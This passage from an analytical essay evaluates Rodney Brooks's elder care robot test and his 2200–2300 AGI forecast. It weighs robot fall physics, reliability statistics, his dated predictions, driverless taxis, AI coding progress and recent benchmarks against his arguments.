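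Brooks's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. When another reader proposed using other kinds of sensor, he answered that he objected only to learning from ordinary video, which Tesla and Figure had promised to do. Some manufacturers are already adding touch sensing. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands can sense contact and control their force, but that the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy it needs for everyday chores.

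Both sides have money at stake. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that Physical Intelligence hopes to raise at least $1 billion. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, where Holson also works, sells wheeled robots to warehouses. Brooks says investors have asked him why anyone would want them if humanoids will soon take over most human jobs. The company's website reprints Fernholz's *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile about his case against humanoids. Brooks's experience of building robots, including humanoids, is a good reason to take him seriously, but he also gains if customers believe him.

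### When a robot falls

A walking robot would be unsafe to lean on even if it had better hands. Brooks explains that today's humanoids use powerful motors to correct every wobble and stay upright. The legs normally push the extra energy into the floor within a fraction of a second, but if the robot falls, that energy goes into swinging its metal legs. Pressing an emergency stop may make things worse, because a balancing robot falls over without power. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it walks, which rules out helping Rodney to the bathroom.

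Danger grows quickly with size, so a child-sized robot that seems harmless is little evidence that an adult-sized one would be safe. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its width and depth also double, so its mass is multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Brooks concludes that it needs at least eight times as much energy to move in the same way. A simple fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also drops twice as far.

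In January Brooks mistakenly restated this as danger growing with the cube of a robot's weight, but his derivation uses the cube of its height. For robots of equal height, the energy of a fall is proportional to weight, so halving the weight halves the energy. Making humanoids lighter therefore helps less than his January wording implies.

Brooks also says that light robots are too weak to support an old person. According to Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*, NEO weighs only 30 kilograms, and 1X says it can lift 70 and carry 25. Even if those figures are right, strong motors are not enough to support someone, because a light robot is easy to pull over. Suppose NEO stands still with its centre of mass 15 centimetres inside the edge of its feet, and Rodney grabs it one metre above the floor. It begins to tip when he pulls sideways with a force of 30 × 9.8 × 0.15 ≈ 44 newtons, roughly the weight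 of a full four-litre bottle of water. It could lean back or take a step, as a human carer would, but it has much less weight to lean with.

A walking care robot has to be heavy enough to hold Rodney up but light enough not to crush him. A wide, heavy base on wheels would avoid much of this conflict, but the robot couldn't climb stairs. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels, and his company sells wheeled robots.

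A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that engineers were already extending industrial safety standards to cover humanoids. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure and work near people in industry. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon. Even if the estimate is right, factory workers are mostly fit adults who can step out of a robot's way, unlike many people who need elder care.

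### Seven thousand times out of bed

If ECW helps Rodney out of bed every morning and back into it every night, it does so 730 times a year and 7,300 times in ten years. The table shows what different success rates would mean over that period, assuming each attempt is independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected failures in 7,300 attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73 | Almost certain |
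| 99.9% | About 7 | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.7 | 52% |
| 99.9999% (one failure in a million) | 0.007 | 0.7% |

Warehouse robots that pick up varied items are among the most reliable machines Epoch AI examined. Roboticists put their success rate above 99 percent, possibly at 99.9 percent. At 99.9 percent, ECW would fail Rodney about seven times. When a warehouse robot cannot handle an item, it calls a person, and the delay does not harm the item. If ECW stopped to ask for help while moving Rodney from his bed to his chair, he might have fallen by the time help arrived.

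Not every failure would injure Rodney. A robot that detected a poor grip before lifting could let go and try again, as Figure's robot did after missing a toy. The risk of injury depends on how often the robot fails after taking his weight. It is also optimistic to assume that failures are independent, because a worn joint or a new medicine that makes Rodney dizzy could cause several in one week.

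Proving that a robot is safe enough would take years. If a robot completes n attempts without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a thousand, ECW would need 3,000 perfect attempts, or about four years in Rodney's house. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need three million, which would take 1,000 robots in 1,000 homes just over four years. The elder care test requires only that ECW do as well as a person, and human carers have accidents too, so the standard may be less strict than one in a million. An examiner would have to find out how often good carers drop people before deciding how long to watch the robot.

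## Does the test support Brooks's forecast that human-level AI is centuries away?

The elder care test gives good reason to think that no robot will do the whole job for many years. That is a more modest forecast than Brooks's, and the test provides no basis for a date like 2200. AI has also advanced quickly since 2018 on work that needs no body, including some that Brooks thought AI was extremely far from doing.

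### 2200, or perhaps 2300

For *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, the writer Martin Ford asked leading figures in AI when there would be at least a 50 percent chance that human-level AI existed. Eighteen gave a year. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that the earliest was 2029, from the technologist Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was 2200, from Brooks.

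The eighteen answers averaged 2099. In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he might have skewed the average a little, and that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks. His answer of 2200 raised the average by only about six years, since the other seventeen answers average about 2093. If he had said 2300, the average would have been about 2105.

About a year later, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks wrote that he usually predicts "ten or twenty times longer" than the second most pessimistic person surveyed. That cannot be true of Ford's survey. The other seventeen respondents expected to wait 75 years on average, so the most pessimistic of them expected to wait at least that long. Brooks's 182 years was therefore at most about two and a half times that person's estimate.

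When a reader asked how he had worked out 2300, Brooks replied that he chose it to show the "absolute inanity" of predicting when we will understand intelligence. The number is therefore more a protest than an estimate. But he later gave a similar timescale in an interview, Malik's *iRobot Founder* (2025), saying that AGI "could be 300 years away".

### Predictions that come true when nothing happens

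Brooks is more careful with his other forecasts. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on January 1, 2018, Brooks (2018) gave a long list of predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. NET 2028 means "no earlier than" 2028, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks predicted that a robot that could physically help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, and that one that understands people as a six-year-old does would not arrive in his lifetime. He did not equate physical care with AGI, since the earliest date he allowed for such care was 172 years before his date for AGI.

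The elder care test requires much more than physical help. One of the four abilities Brooks wants is the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and he expects no robot to match even a six-year-old before 2050. His predictions therefore imply that no robot will pass the test before then, but they don't indicate how long after 2050 it might take and can't account for the remaining 150 years to 2200.

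In July 2026 Brooks marked the care prediction as correct because he saw no chance of such a robot by the end of 2027. He is probably right. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so this one would be correct whether the robot arrived in 2028 or 2128. Brooks acknowledges this. He now thinks his forecasts for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them "not wrong".

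Brooks's record does show that he is good at resisting hype over periods of about ten years. His newest forecasts, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, also span about ten years. They cover humanoid robots, self-driving cars and language models up to 2036, but not AGI.

Brooks blames part of the delay in care robots on money. In 2018 he assumed that research funders would notice the coming shortage of carers and pay for the basic science, but they did not. If he is right, the lack of a care robot is partly due to low funding, so it is weaker evidence of how hard general intelligence is. Brooks writes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that technology companies are now spending tens of billions of dollars on humanoids. But in January 2026 he wrote that safe physical care depends on solving problems of design, materials and engineering that more data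 will not fix.

### From one job to a date

Brooks never set out a formal argument that leads from the elder care test to a forecast. This is a reconstruction from his 2018 essay:

1. An AGI could do any job that an ordinary person can learn, including ECW's.
2. That job takes many abilities that machines lack.
3. Researchers need decades to give machines each of these abilities.
4. AGI is therefore a long way off.

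Anyone who defines AGI by cognitive ability alone will reject the first step. Brooks could answer by using SLP, the ward planner, instead of the elder care worker, but the forecast would then depend on how quickly machines learn to do work that doesn't require a body.

Even if all three premises are true, "a long way" could be a few decades. Brooks says it took thirty years to get from backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, to deep learning. If seven missing abilities each took thirty years, developing them one after another would take 210 years, but developing them all at once would take thirty. Brooks thinks the later problems will look different after researchers make progress on the earlier ones. Some of the work may therefore have to be done in sequence, but he does not argue that all of it must.

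### The argument from driverless cars

Brooks made an explicit argument of this kind in 2019, but about driving. He reasoned that an AGI ought to be able to drive a car, because people can learn to, and that a self-driving car does not need general intelligence. AGI should therefore arrive no earlier than cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

Brooks relied for his driverless car date on Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving car project, who had said that the cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years", or between 2049 and 2069 counting from 2019. Brooks concluded that the experts in Ford's book were on average "wildly optimistic" about human-level AI, but their average forecast was 2099, thirty years after the end of Urmson's range. If driverless cars must come before human-level AI, Urmson's range is evidence against Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, but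 not against the average. Brooks's conclusion about the average also depends on his belief that driving is a very low bound, and he doesn't estimate how low.

A reader raised another difficulty by quoting interviews in which Urmson expected small driverless services within five years, followed by decades of expansion. Brooks replied that those services would not use cars that could drive on any road at any time, which he thought Urmson placed 30 to 50 years away. If the reader understood Urmson correctly, though, much of that time would go to building and selling the cars. An AGI could exist long before most people owned a driverless car.

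Driverless taxis have since arrived sooner than Brooks expected. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a service that let riders choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He later acknowledged that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that by August 2026 Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in the city.

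Brooks does not accept that these cars drive themselves in the way companies originally promised. In July he described three groups of people who help them. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way when its software can't resolve a situation, and gig workers go out to shut doors passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark signals that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

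His objection is fair, and an examiner should raise it against a care robot with hidden operators. The progress is still real, however, because Waymo's remote staff give occasional instructions while the car does the steering and braking. Nobody has yet built a car that can go anywhere, so Brooks's lower bound still holds, but the task he chose as an example of slow progress has progressed faster than he forecast.

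### Seven hard things

In the third part of his 2018 essay, Brooks listed seven abilities that the AI of the time could hardly manage at all.

| Ability | One of Brooks's examples | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing that a stop sign is red in any light | No, only sensors |
| Manipulation | Taking keys out of a pocket without looking | Yes |
| Reading a book | Supplying the common sense that the author leaves out | No |
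| Diagnosis and repair | Assembling flat-pack furniture from the instructions | Partly |
| Relating behaviour to maps | Simulating how patients and staff would move around a planned ward | Not for planning |
| Writing or debugging a program | Working out what a few lines of unfamiliar code do | No |
| Bonding with people | Responding to a person's tone of voice and gaze | Partly |

Robots remain poor at manipulation, as Brooks expected, but machines have become better at reading than he expected. He borrowed a question from Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus about whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and current chatbots easily answer questions like it. In Malik's interview, Brooks described pasting a question in Chinese into ChatGPT and getting back a biography of the artist Ai Weiwei. He said this challenges our ideas of what it means to understand language,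 and that fifteen years earlier he would have said such a system could not work.

Brooks was most wrong about programming. In 2018 he wrote that AI systems able to read, debug and improve code were "about as far away as it is possible to be". To show why, he wrote a one-line routine that reverses a list, replaced its meaningful names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One experimented by running it and worked out part of the answer, while the other simulated it in his head and on paper until he had the answer. Brooks argued that no AI could do anything close to this, because if one could, it would be in every programmer's tools and productivity would be "through the roof".

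Programmers now routinely use AI coding tools, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It also finds mistakes in code that people wrote. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft had fixed more flaws in one month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume.

In January 2026 Brooks conceded "real progress" on coding assistants but called programming a "narrow use field". This fits his distinction between performance and competence, since a model can write a good program and still have no competence at lifting an elderly person. It fits less well with his 2018 essay, where he used programming to illustrate human intelligence and said that programmers rely on spatial models and on simulating the world. If programming is narrow, AI's inability to program was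 never much evidence that AGI was far away.

The mistake also matters because Brooks had dismissed the idea that an AI might rapidly improve itself, on the grounds that it could not understand its own code. That obstacle has largely gone. Others remain, because a language model stores most of what it has learned in billions of numerical weights that researchers do not understand well. But an AI can help write the software that trains its successor without understanding those weights.

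### Work like the ward planner's

Nobody seems to have tested an AI on Brooks's dialysis ward task. The nearest evidence comes from tests on other professional work done at a computer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as the professionals'. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

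That is a very large improvement for thirteen months, though the model still fell short on most projects. Freelance clients have also already decided what to ask for, whereas SLP has to work out which needs the hospital forgot to mention.

Epoch AI was less impressed when it tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

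Those habits would be serious faults in a ward planner, because Brooks does not allow it to reuse existing designs. A planner that settles for its first draft and overrates it would also struggle to learn from a sceptical insurer. On this evidence, no model could do SLP's job in late 2026. But the change in the freelance scores makes it hard to believe that models are two centuries away from doing it.

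Some forecasters think AGI may be little more than a year away. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

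Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap between these forecasts and Brooks's. But Brooks told Malik that AGI means a machine that can do everything "we do with our brain". Under that definition, the weakness of robot hands doesn't support his forecast, so he and the forecasters disagree about more than definitions.

### Why centuries?

Brooks thinks human-level AI is centuries away mainly because he suspects that computation may be the wrong thing to build intelligence from. This argument has little to do with elder care. In Malik's interview, he compares AI researchers to Isaac Newton, who spent decades trying to turn lead into gold by chemistry. Newton couldn't succeed that way because the task requires changing the nucleus of the atom, which nobody then knew existed.

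Brooks had made a similar point by comparing deep learning to an aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no improvement to aeroplanes will ever reach. He predicted that the basic design of current AI would not reach human-level intelligence even after a hundred years of improvement. He added that nobody knows how hard it will be to invent the equivalent of the rocket, or how long it will take.

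If nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, then 2300 is no better supported than 2050. Somebody might find the missing idea next year, or find that no new idea is needed. A commenter on the essay pointed out that nothing useful lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas AI may produce many working pieces of a mind on the way to a whole one. Brooks had also been confident that language models could not work, and his surprise when they did is a reason for him to take early dates more seriously.

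### Danger without a body

Brooks wrote in 2019 that if AGI is far away, we can't say anything sensible today about its promises or threats, because it will arrive in a world we can't predict. He went further in Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared*, saying that AI "is not inherently powerful" and might become so only in hundreds of years.

The main objection is that AI can do great good or harm without a body, and without being an AGI. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first, are withholding the methods, and say that the public faces no immediate threat. Banks may still have to replace their encryption, even though no robot at the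 time could reliably help an elderly person out of bed.

In his flight analogy, Brooks expects AI short of human level to have "enormous economic, cultural, and geopolitical impact", and he notes that aeroplanes had completely transformed warfare within four decades. The objection therefore applies mostly to people who would use his forecast to dismiss the risks of AI in general.

His conclusion about distant threats is doubtful even for AGI. Engineers wrote the new "post-quantum" encryption standards to resist quantum computers powerful enough to break today's codes. Nobody has built such a computer, and Brooks suggests that one might take another 500 years at the past rate of progress. Yet according to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect those standards, and both companies are hurrying to adopt them. Standards written to prepare for a machine that might be centuries away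 have therefore turned out to be useful against a different machine that already exists.

In August 2026 Brooks gave a more general reason for patience. He distinguishes four time scales that he thinks people confuse:

- **Research.** A new idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- **Hype.** Excitement can spread within months and vanish as quickly.
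- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes twenty years or more, and hardware longer.
- **Reshaping the economy.** This has taken more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use, as with electricity in the home.

A reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter. Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different, and that there is no reason to think so now. He may be right about the economy, but he offered no measurements, and the rise in the freelance scores is at least some reason to ask whether this time is different. His research timescale also gives little support to his AGI date. Ten or twenty years is far short of 2200 unless AGI needs many such ideas in succession.

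The slower timescales apply to technologies that have to spread before they matter. One group can do damage with a method for breaking encryption, without factories or customers. Defending against it means replacing software on an enormous number of machines, which is the kind of work Brooks expects to take decades.
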